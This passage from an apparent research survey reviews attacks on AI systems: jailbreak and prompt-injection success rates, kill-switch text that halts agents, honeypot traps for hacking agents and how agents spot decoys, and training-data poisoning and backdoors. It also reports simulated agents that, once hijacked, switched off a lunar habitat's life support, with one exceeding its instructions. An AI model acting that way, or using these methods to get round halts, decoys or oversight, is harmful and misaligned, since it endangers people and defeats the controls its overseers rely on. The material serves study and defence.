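To forecast how people would do, they assumed that a human attacker scores 0.898. If the target scores 0.95, the logits are 2.18 and 2.94, the gap is about −0.77, and the right-hand side is 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12. The success rate is then s = 1/(1 + e^2.12), or about 11%. By the same calculation, the person would succeed with 31% of requests against a target with an equal score, and with 0.7% against one that scores 0.99.

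### Extending the curve to a superintelligence

The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family was tested once on data outside the fit, and it closely predicted how well attacks would work on leading models from OpenAI and Google. All of those models were more capable than any of the attackers. This supports the general direction of the trend and modest extrapolation from it.

A numerical forecast for a superintelligence would be much less reliable. An exam score can't exceed 1, so it can't measure how far a system surpasses the best humans. Near the top of the scale, tiny differences in score also change the forecast greatly. If the target's score rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the forecast for the human attacker falls about fiftyfold, though the target has answered only nine more questions per thousand correctly. A few mistakes in the exam's answer key could therefore affect the forecast more than a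 real difference in ability.

The experiment included no human attackers, and a person who learns from each attempt may do better than the four automated methods. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger method shifts the curve in the attacker's favour. People could also use an AI to attack for them. If that AI scored 0.97 on the exam, the forecast success rate against a target scoring 0.99 would be about 6%, not 0.7%.

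Factors other than capability also mattered. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how their developer trained them. Some of them often refused harmless requests too. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

The Go adversary is the biggest challenge to the extrapolation. It beat KataGo despite being weaker than an amateur, when a rule based on the capability gap would have predicted almost no wins. The two results are compatible because the adversary had practised against KataGo itself without limit, whereas the language models had 25 attempts per request and relied on general ability. The language models' success correlated best with exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, which led Panfilov and colleagues to suspect that they worked partly by persuasion. A gap in general ability may be a good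 guide to whether one system can persuade another, but not to whether a long search can find an input that makes a system malfunction.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might not hold if someone trained a weak model specifically to attack, but add that the specialised attackers built so far often work poorly on newer targets. The second condition, that the attacker can find a flaw, therefore depends heavily on access. A less capable attacker will probably fail if it has a few dozen tries and no copy to practise on, but its lower general ability may matter much less if it has long access to a fixed copy.

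### More time to think

Letting a model think for longer makes it more capable without changing its weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) that this can also make it harder to fool. They tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini without training them to resist the attacks.

In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. Longer thinking also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages, to zero in most settings. But when the model was thinking very little, a little more thinking sometimes helped the attacker. Zaremba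 and colleagues believe this happened because the model needed some thought to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

More thinking did not help when the rules were unclear, because for many harmful requests the attacker could find a version that the model's policy arguably allowed. Results were more mixed in a trial with forty human testers, who needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest of five levels of thinking, around 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts is a real gain, but it would not stop a patient attacker.

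Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), varying the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Judged by their final answers, the models generally improved as the limit rose. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

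The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure wherever forbidden content appeared in the chain of thought. By that measure, the robustness of another model to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain the reversal by simple probability. If each token carries a chance of at least p of being a bad one, the chance of at least one bad token in L tokens is at least

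1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, that comes to 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The measure ignores the final answer, and a model may write down an injected instruction only to reject it, so this does not mean that a model becomes easier to mislead whenever an attacker can read its reasoning. An attacker benefits if the reasoning itself reveals a secret, or if the model can use tools before it finishes thinking. For disabling a system, the results on final answers matter more, and in those results longer thinking usually helped the model or made no difference. In the competition on agents, however, extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

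### Figures for leading models in 2026

Developers report robustness tests in system cards, documents that describe how they evaluated a model before release. The table gives figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published during 2026. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for browser agents and the benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan come from The Decoder. The coding results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of a system card. The last two rows are based on refusal rates that OpenAI published.

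| Model | Test | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection in coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection through a graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt injection in coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
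| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection of browser agents, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 8.5% |

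Newer models did better on several of these tests, but greater capability does not seem to be the main reason. OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's improvement. Opus 5 scored better than Fable 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall. There were also setbacks, such as Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

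How the attack reaches the model can matter more than which model it is. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but often failed to when working through a graphical interface, even with extended thinking on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

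The number of attempts also matters. Attacks on Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, 20 would have been enough to reach 98%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. A low rate after a few attempts, such as the 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15, can therefore mean either that the model resists nearly everything or that the attacker has not yet found a case that works.

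## Text that halts, stalls or diverts an AI agent

In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the crew disable an android with the liar paradox. One man tells it that everything a second man says is a lie, and the second man says that he is lying. The android can't work out whether the statement is true and shuts down. Some real programs fail in a similar way. A program that keeps applying a rule until it reaches an answer will run forever if there is no answer, unless somebody stops it.

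A language model uses its layers once for each new token, rather than working on a statement until it decides whether the statement is true. This produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. A model with 7 billion weights does about two operations per weight, or about 14 billion per token, whether or not the text contains a paradox. Longer texts add some work, but harder texts of the same length do not. The model has also learned from many discussions of the liar paradox, so it will probably just explain it. If a hotel put the paradox on its web page, the travel agent would most likely ignore it and book the room.

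Real slowdown attacks use text to make the model read and write more tokens, though text can't change the number of weights.

### Making a model think for too long

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues described such attacks in *Sponge Examples* (2020). They searched for inputs that made image and language models use as much energy and time as possible, and raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. Strange strings of characters take a language model more computation because it splits them into many tokens, and they may also lead to a long output.

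Reasoning models give an attacker more opportunity to cause delays because the amount they write before answering isn't fixed. Kumar, Roh and colleagues exploited this in *OverThink* (2025) by hiding unrelated puzzles in documents that a model would consult to answer a question. The models worked on the puzzles too, and took up to 18 times as long to answer one set of questions and up to 46 times as long on another.

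The attack was designed to leave the answers correct, so it wastes the operator's time and money without making the model less able. Operators can also limit how many tokens a model may write. If the travel agent hit that limit on one hotel's page, its program could drop the page and try another hotel. To halt the agent altogether, an attacker would need to put such text in nearly everything the agent reads, or find text that makes it give up the task.

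### KILLBENCH

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text can make an agent abandon its task. It is the closest anyone has come to testing a kill switch that people could operate from outside. In the benchmark, an agent browses a website to carry out a harmful task. The defender can only add text to the site, as its owner could, and has no access to the agent's weights or the computer running it.

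The benchmark has 550 attack prompts covering eight kinds of harmful task. Five kinds (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from an earlier benchmark and have 50 prompts each. Lee and colleagues added three kinds that agents are less likely to refuse, with 100 prompts each: collecting personal data, writing divisive posts, and scanning a website for security holes. They rewrote every request in ten known jailbreak styles, because leading models refused the plain versions before reaching the kill-switch text.

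The tests covered four agent configurations. The default agent read pages as text, a multimodal agent also used images, and a third agent had standing instructions to ignore any halt signal on a page. Each of these three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth ran only on a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training, making thirteen combinations of agent and model.

There were also four kinds of kill-switch text. The first was a forged order that imitated a message from the agent's platform telling it to stop. The second was a legal notice that banned automated visitors and cited laws on computer misuse. The third was a meaningless string of characters, which Lee and colleagues optimised to make a small Llama model refuse. They used the model's weights to calculate which changes to the string would make a refusal more likely, much as attackers do with images.

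The fourth text, AUTOGUARD, was meant to lead the agent to conclude for itself that its task was illegitimate. A language model wrote candidate texts and revised them according to how agents reacted, which produced a library of 100. A second search tried these on several models and all ten styles of jailbreak, and kept the best. None of the models used in this search appeared in the final test.

| Kill-switch text | Mean halt rate over the 13 combinations | Harmless tasks completed by GPT-5.2 |
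|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AUTOGUARD | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Forged order | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The halt rate is the share of runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, excluding runs where it had already refused the task. For example, if an agent refuses the task in 20 of 100 runs before reading the text, and the text immediately stops it in 40 of the other 80, the halt rate is 50%.

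The highest halt rate was 98.11%, for AUTOGUARD against the multimodal agent running on Grok-4.3. Outside text can therefore stop some current agents almost every time. But the halt rate varied widely between models. Averaged over the four texts, it was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. Someone facing a hostile agent might not know which model it runs on, and so could not predict how likely the text was to work.

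Telling the agent in advance to ignore halt signals removed most of the effect. With such instructions, the share of all Grok-4.3 runs that AUTOGUARD stopped fell from 71.27% to 31.07%. Across the four models, the average halt rate fell from 56.8% to 16.4% for AUTOGUARD and from 62.9% to 7.7% for the forged order. This is a serious weakness in a kill switch, because anyone who runs a hostile agent can easily add such instructions, and an agent that writes its own instructions might add them too.

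The model without safety training never refused a task unprompted, but AUTOGUARD halted it in 39.47% of runs, the forged order in 36.35% and the legal notice in only 0.16%. The notice seems to depend on training to follow the law, whereas the other two exploit the model's tendency to treat text on a page as an instruction, which remained after its safety training was removed.

The optimised string did worst, although its method is closest to the attacks that fool image classifiers. Lee and colleagues also tested it on the Llama model they had used to make it, in the same kind of context. The share of runs halted rose only to 14.0% on the kinds of task used in the search, and was 2.4% on the others. The effect of such a string depends on the exact model and surrounding text, and a defender outside the system controls neither. A stronger search might find better strings, but on this evidence,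 text the agent can understand works much better.

### What the kill switch does to other agents

Lee and colleagues also tested the four texts on an agent doing 250 harmless tasks. The agent completed 78.66% of them without any kill-switch text, 22.00% with AUTOGUARD, and almost none with the forged order or the legal notice. The optimised string reduced completion less, but it also hardly stopped harmful agents. They ran this test only on GPT-5.2.

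In an emergency, people might accept losing many useful agents to stop one dangerous one. The result still matters because it suggests why the texts work. The forged order and the legal notice stop nearly any agent that obeys them, whatever it is doing. AUTOGUARD is a little more selective, perhaps because its text prompts the agent to judge the task. A switch that stops obedient agents but misses those told to ignore it would mostly stop the wrong agents.

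### Why the halt rates are upper bounds

Kill-switch text can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind of failure. Lee and colleagues inserted the text into the second page that the agent visited in every run, and used a single method of turning pages into text, so every agent that had not already refused was certain to read it. Outside the laboratory, the chance of stopping an agent is:

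P(stops) = P(reads the text) × P(stops, given that it reads the text)

The halt rate estimates only the last factor. If a hostile agent read the text in half its runs and the halt rate was 47.1%, the text would stop it in about 24% of all runs. A real agent might never open the page, might cut it short to save space, or might work from screenshots that leave out hidden text. These figures are therefore upper bounds on how well these particular texts would work against these agents, though someone might write a more effective text.

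The halts were also mild. Lee and colleagues counted an agent as halted if it ended the task, or if it kept refusing while its program retried up to three times. They didn't restart it in a fresh session or give the task to a second agent that hadn't seen the page. The benchmark is good evidence, within a single run, about the fourth condition, that the effect is to disable, but it doesn't test the fifth, that the system and its copies do not recover. The figure for each combination of agent, model and text comes from a single pass through the prompts, so small differences, such as AUTOGUARD's lead over the forged order, mean little.

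### Traps for AI hackers

Computer-security researchers have a more immediate reason to disable agents, because criminals and spies already use them to break into computers. Many of the researchers' defences are versions of the honeypot, a decoy system that has no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that uses prompt injection to defend against hacking agents. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to break into. Once an agent has broken into one, the decoy's reply includes an instruction that a person looking at the screen would not see. The decoy sends the instruction only after the break-in because breaking in is evidence of bad intent, and because an agent that has just made progress is easier to steer.

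In one version, the instruction sends the agent into a maze of fake folders. Each folder it opens contains more, with names that suggest valuable data, and a listing can be long enough to fill much of the model's context. Pasquini and colleagues never saw an agent turn back. In another version, the agent gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The defender can then switch the agent off instead of only stalling it.

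The tests of Mantis used three deliberately vulnerable practice computers and agents that ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten runs for each set-up. Mantis cut the best agent program's break-ins to the real target from nine or ten runs out of ten to one or none. Across the tests, it sabotaged the attacker more than 95% of the time. Each attack had a limit of 30 rounds, so "never turned back" means within that limit.

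Planted text was much less effective against newer agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 13 fixed lures, including prompt injections, around 15 vulnerable web applications. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had three attempts at breaking into every application. They broke into the real application in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application with no defence, and in the same number with all the lures in place.

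According to their records, the agents ignored six of the lures because these had nothing to do with what they were trying at the time. They dropped another five after one or two checks, and the remaining two did not distract them from an attack that was already working. The comparison with Mantis isn't exact, since Mantis delivers its text only after the agent has entered a decoy. But Pasquini, first author on the Mantis paper, has moved away from the method too. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, and its newer traps identify the attacking model without using such instructions.

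Later defences give the agent false information instead of orders. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a fake part of a web application that adapts its replies to what the agent does. When the agent seems committed, the trap requests the secret key the agent uses to access its language model, as if the key were part of the break-in. In 48 runs, the success rate of attacks on the real target fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, and the trap captured a key in 18.8%.

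All nine captured keys came from two agent programs running on DeepSeek models. Agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Another program, Strix, was safe because it kept the key where its hacking tools couldn't reach it. The company that supplies the model could shut off an agent by cancelling its stolen key, but this wouldn't stop an agent that holds its own weights.

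### Decoys that grow around the agent

AgentSnare's own defence was far more effective than the fixed lures, and agents facing it broke into none of the 60 real targets. As an agent explores the decoy, a small language model generates plausible content for it to find, such as a configuration file with a password in it. Ordinary software checks each addition against a record of everything the agent has already seen, so the password still works ten steps later and a deleted file stays deleted. Agents spent 49.9% of their actions in the decoy, and 89.5% of their claims to have finished were based on fake evidence.

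The decoy-writing model was trained on a simulated attacker. For each step, another model proposed several decoys, the simulation tried each one, and the decoy that best held the attacker's attention went into the training data. The simulated attacker ran on a model other than the four in the main test. The second condition can therefore sometimes be met without access to the target, at least when the weakness is a habit that many agents share. But the agents kept sending some requests to the real application, and each had a budget of 200 actions, so a longer attack might have got through.

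*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that cuts an attacking agent off from the real application. Before any attack, the system reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and passwords to suit it. A visitor who uses one of these is from then on sent to an isolated copy of the application, without being told. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications with no defence and 5 of 40 with this one. ARTEX, an attack program that real intruders have used, broke into 20 of 40 with no defence and none with this one, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications not used in designing the defence, its break-ins fell from 15 to none.

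In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX broke into the copy. It was as active as before and could still find working attacks, but its target was worthless. This diversion lasts only while the defender controls what the agent sees. An agent that came back under a new identity would start again with access to the real application.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a small experiment with decoy passwords. An agent running on a model with 4 billion weights stole protected records in all 20 runs when the server leaked a real password. It stole none when the leak was closed, and none when the server leaked a fake password instead. The decoy prevented no more theft than closing the leak did, but it identified the intruder in 19 of 20 runs. In a separate trial, a harmless agent that already had the correct password used the fake one instead, and the system cut it off.

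### Recognising a decoy

Most of these tests used agents that nobody had warned about traps. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of an attacking agent that differed only in their prompts. One had to judge what it found without help, while the other received a guide to the known signs of popular honeypots, such as replies that real equipment would not give. Across 1,544 attack reports from three reasoning models, the agent identified 19% of the honeypots without the guide and 97% with it. For decoys imitating industrial equipment, the rate rose from 11% to 97%. The agent with the guide wrongly called the real service a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

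The telltale signs turned up about equally often in both versions, so the uninformed agent saw the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. The weakness looks shallow, since a paragraph of advice removed most of it. Cordeiro and colleagues also let the informed agent attack the decoys it had found. It could freeze one decoy while it still appeared to be working, and make another report false data to its owner.

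Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, designed an attacking agent that tries to avoid decoys. The agent had a limited budget and faced 20 machines, 8 of them decoys. It scored each machine for signs of deception, skipped the most suspicious, and checked again after breaking in. One of the later checks was whether the machine could send data out, which the decoys in the test could not do. This policy lets an attacker limit the time it spends in decoys.

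The 97% applies to widely used honeypots with published flaws. A decoy built afresh for each visitor, such as AgentSnare's, has no published signs that give it away. When AgentSnare's makers tested it against Rouxii running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii broke into 3 of 15 applications with no defence and none with AgentSnare. Rouxii was warier about its results, though, and 77.6% of its claims rested on fake evidence, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary agent on the same model. Because there were only three successes to prevent, this is a weak test of whether a decoy can fool an attacker that expects one.

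An agent that distrusted everything it read couldn't use the web, so its safety depends on telling good information from bad. More capable models are probably better at this, as with the jailbreaks and injections in the previous section. Convincing fakes are still possible, but they take more work and require control over much of what the agent sees.

### When hostile text makes an agent dangerous

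Text can divert an agent from its task without leaving it idle. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) reports simulations from October 2026 that put agents in charge of life support for four people in a lunar habitat. The agent worked in shifts of four simulated hours. From the seventh shift, a hostile message accompanied the instrument readings it had to check. The attacker could only try to persuade the agent that keeping the crew alive was not its job, and could not falsify the readings or touch the equipment.

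Of 720 runs that passed technical checks, 35 ended with the whole crew dead and life support switched off. In 38 full-length runs without an attack, no agent switched off life support. The outcome depended heavily on how the agent's standing instructions described the channel carrying the message. In the runs the table covers, the instructions described it as a trusted source of assignments.

| Model | Runs | Agent shut down life support | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead |
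|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6, first set | 16 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6, second set | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4.7 refused in all six runs when it received exactly the same text but the instructions described the channel as messages from a peer. Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support, whatever the channel. GPT-6 did much better than GPT-5.6, but it may be vulnerable to other attacks. Habdank had chosen and refined these attacks for their success against earlier models and did not adapt them to the new ones. The two sets of GPT-5.6 runs used different messages, standing instructions and mixes of model versions, so it is hard to say why the agents in the second set usually switched the equipment back on.

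In 45 of the 90 runs in which the lethal message led to a shutdown, agents restored life support at least once without outside help, though in 26 of those they later switched it off again. GPT-5.6 restored it in 20% of shifts after readings showed high carbon dioxide, compared with 7% when the level was low, which suggests that the readings could weaken the message's effect. For Grok, the readings made almost no difference.

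The agents may not have believed that anyone was in danger. In 75% of runs, Grok 4.7 described its surroundings as a simulation before the attack began. But it also did so in five of the six trusted-channel runs in which it cut life support, so recognising the simulation did not make it behave more safely.

Habdank wrote the messages to cause harm, so we can't infer from the deaths how often an attempt to halt an agent would go wrong this way. But they show that an agent can lose its original aim and keep all its abilities. In 70 of the 90 runs, the agent worked out which equipment to switch off before the message named any. One Grok 4.6 agent then went beyond the message's instructions by switching off the water processing and the ventilation between compartments.

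## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, unlike hostile text that the model reads on a web page. An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything or to install a backdoor, which lets the model work normally until a trigger appears. These aims require very different amounts of poisoned data.

### Outvoting the clean data

With enough training, a language model's predictions approach the frequencies in its data. Suppose that N_c clean documents complete a sentence one way and N_p poisoned documents complete it another way. As a rough guide, which ignores what the model infers from related text, the poisoned completion gets a probability of

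P = N_p / (N_p + N_c)

If 10,000 pages name Paris as the capital of France and 250 name Copenhagen, the model should give Copenhagen a probability of 250/10,250, or about 2.4%. An attacker would need more than 10,000 false pages to make Copenhagen the likelier answer, and that would corrupt only one fact. To lower the model's general ability, the attacker would have to outnumber the accurate pages on a great many subjects.

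If a trigger phrase appears in no clean documents, N_c is zero and P is 1, however large the rest of the training data is. The attacker only has to supply enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the pattern.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many examples that takes. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a training budget, so the largest model read about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each combining ordinary writing with a trigger phrase and random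 tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

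perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means the average token was as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

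The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share of the training data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which read about 12 billion tokens, it was 0.0035%.

### Why the number surprised researchers

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, mostly poisoned 0.1% of it, and found that a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish worked with as little as 0.001%. Out of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and 0.001% is about 1,500. The largest model in the 2025 study was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, but it needed no more than the 250 poisoned documents that the smallest did.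 If the percentage were what mattered, it would have needed about 5,400, and developers would get some protection from training on more text.

The backdoors took hold after the models had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the models' size. This is probably partly because the extra clean text used to train larger models doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives them no examples of sensible writing following the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest makes up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of the training data.

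The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

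Other kinds of poisoning do depend on the proportion of training examples that are poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that makes a model express fondness for one subject whenever the user mentions another. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned examples at a fixed proportion did not make it more effective.

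In its own account of the 250-document study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish. It also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem. The hard part is getting any chosen text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer.

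### What gibberish does to a model

The gibberish backdoor is one of the few attacks in this field that directly disable a model. An AI travel agent with this backdoor would start producing gibberish once it read a hotel page containing the trigger, though probably only until its software removed the page from the model's input.

A backdoor can also make a model worse at many tasks without making its output random. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that whenever a trigger phrase appeared, the poisoned model mostly gave short, incoherent answers, and its accuracy fell sharply across hundreds of tasks. Five poisoned examples per task were enough to cut the average score by 38.8 points. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly above the 46.24 of a model trained on clean data.

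A good backdoor must make the model fail severely when the trigger is present and perform normally otherwise. Successful backdoor experiments are therefore poor evidence that a little bad data makes a model worse in general.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed bad data to the programs that collect text for AI companies. Its makers say they agree with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism, drawing on a report in The Register, quotes an unnamed insider who thinks the technology has spread too far for regulation to stop it. "What's left is weapons", the insider said, and called Poison Fountain one of them. The insider also said that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot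 Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes their purpose more mildly, and says it includes drawing attention to how vulnerable AI systems are.

The project runs a web service that generates new faulty text or code for every request. Owners of other sites can link to it or set up their servers to send its output to visiting crawlers, which are programs that automatically download web pages. The code contains logic errors and other bugs that people might not notice if they read it quickly.

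According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project draws on research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be effective. The 250-document study does not support the project's approach, because Souly and colleagues measured what their models did after a trigger, and the models wrote normally without it. Poison Fountain's documents have no shared trigger. They contain many unrelated mistakes about subjects that the rest of the training data mostly covers correctly, so they have to compete with clean documents, as the false pages about Copenhagen do.

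How much data that would take is unknown. For scale, the estimated ideal training set for a model with 520 billion weights is 11 trillion tokens, and Poison Fountain would have to get about 65 million documents of 1,680 tokens each into it to supply 1% of the total.

### How much junk a model can take

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto deliberately added junk to a training set of about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text. The junk was either random strings of letters or real web pages with their words in random order. At the extreme, there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

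The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did worse with the junk no matter how long it trained. Larger models closed the gap, and one with 330 million weights eventually did slightly better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them. With the eight-to-one mixture, it was still catching up when the researchers stopped. Shuffled pages still carry some information, since words like "France" and "Paris" remain on the same page. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle junk and good data separately, so that the two don't interfere.

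The junk still harmed models that had little training, so it could waste a developer's time and computing power even if it left the finished model unharmed. A model can also separate junk from good text only if the two look different. Mohri and colleagues expect that false content would be harmful if it looked just like good content, such as the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen.

They briefly checked how common such content is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. They took questions from a standard exam, searched the archive for matching pages, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it; in medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at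 least ten to one in all four subjects tested. But the absolute numbers are small, so on an obscure question a handful of convincing false pages might outweigh everything else.

Poison Fountain is therefore more likely to damage a model's knowledge of a rarely used programming library than its command of ordinary Python. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a similar concern about propaganda. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of sites that spreads Russian propaganda, up from 37 a year earlier. Although these are a tiny fraction of the archive's billions of pages, DFRLab expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and more so in languages with less training text. This prediction covers a narrow set of questions and is not a measurement of lost ability.

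### What has reached the training data

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced Poison Fountain's output towards training sets in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 for false facts, misused programming tools and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 68.0% of the sample and identified none in the rest, so nearly a third of it may have been harmless.

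They then looked for the service in Common Crawl. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 14 pages of its output, all from the developer's own address. The one independent site they checked that used the service had no pages in the archive. Fourteen pages is far short of 65 million, though the count probably understates what AI companies have collected, because the companies don't publish what their own crawlers fetch.

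A page in the archive also has to pass the filters developers use to choose training text. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four published sets of filters, three for text and one for code.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% kept | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
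| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0% |

None of the filters checked whether a statement was true. The code filter kept almost as much of the faulty code as of the real code, so the code it kept was about as likely to be defective as the code that went in. The text filters removed more, but most of the text they rejected failed a rule about the proportion of words containing letters, and that rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often.

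Checking facts automatically is harder. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the instructions that human checkers had used to spot defects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human checkers scored 0.92 for agreement with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the humans.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so their study shows that the poison can get through but not that it does damage. No experiment described here has measured a decline in any model caused by Poison Fountain. Discussion on the developer's own forum is more optimistic, with claims that the service works appearing in 39.5% of threads and doubts in 16.3%.

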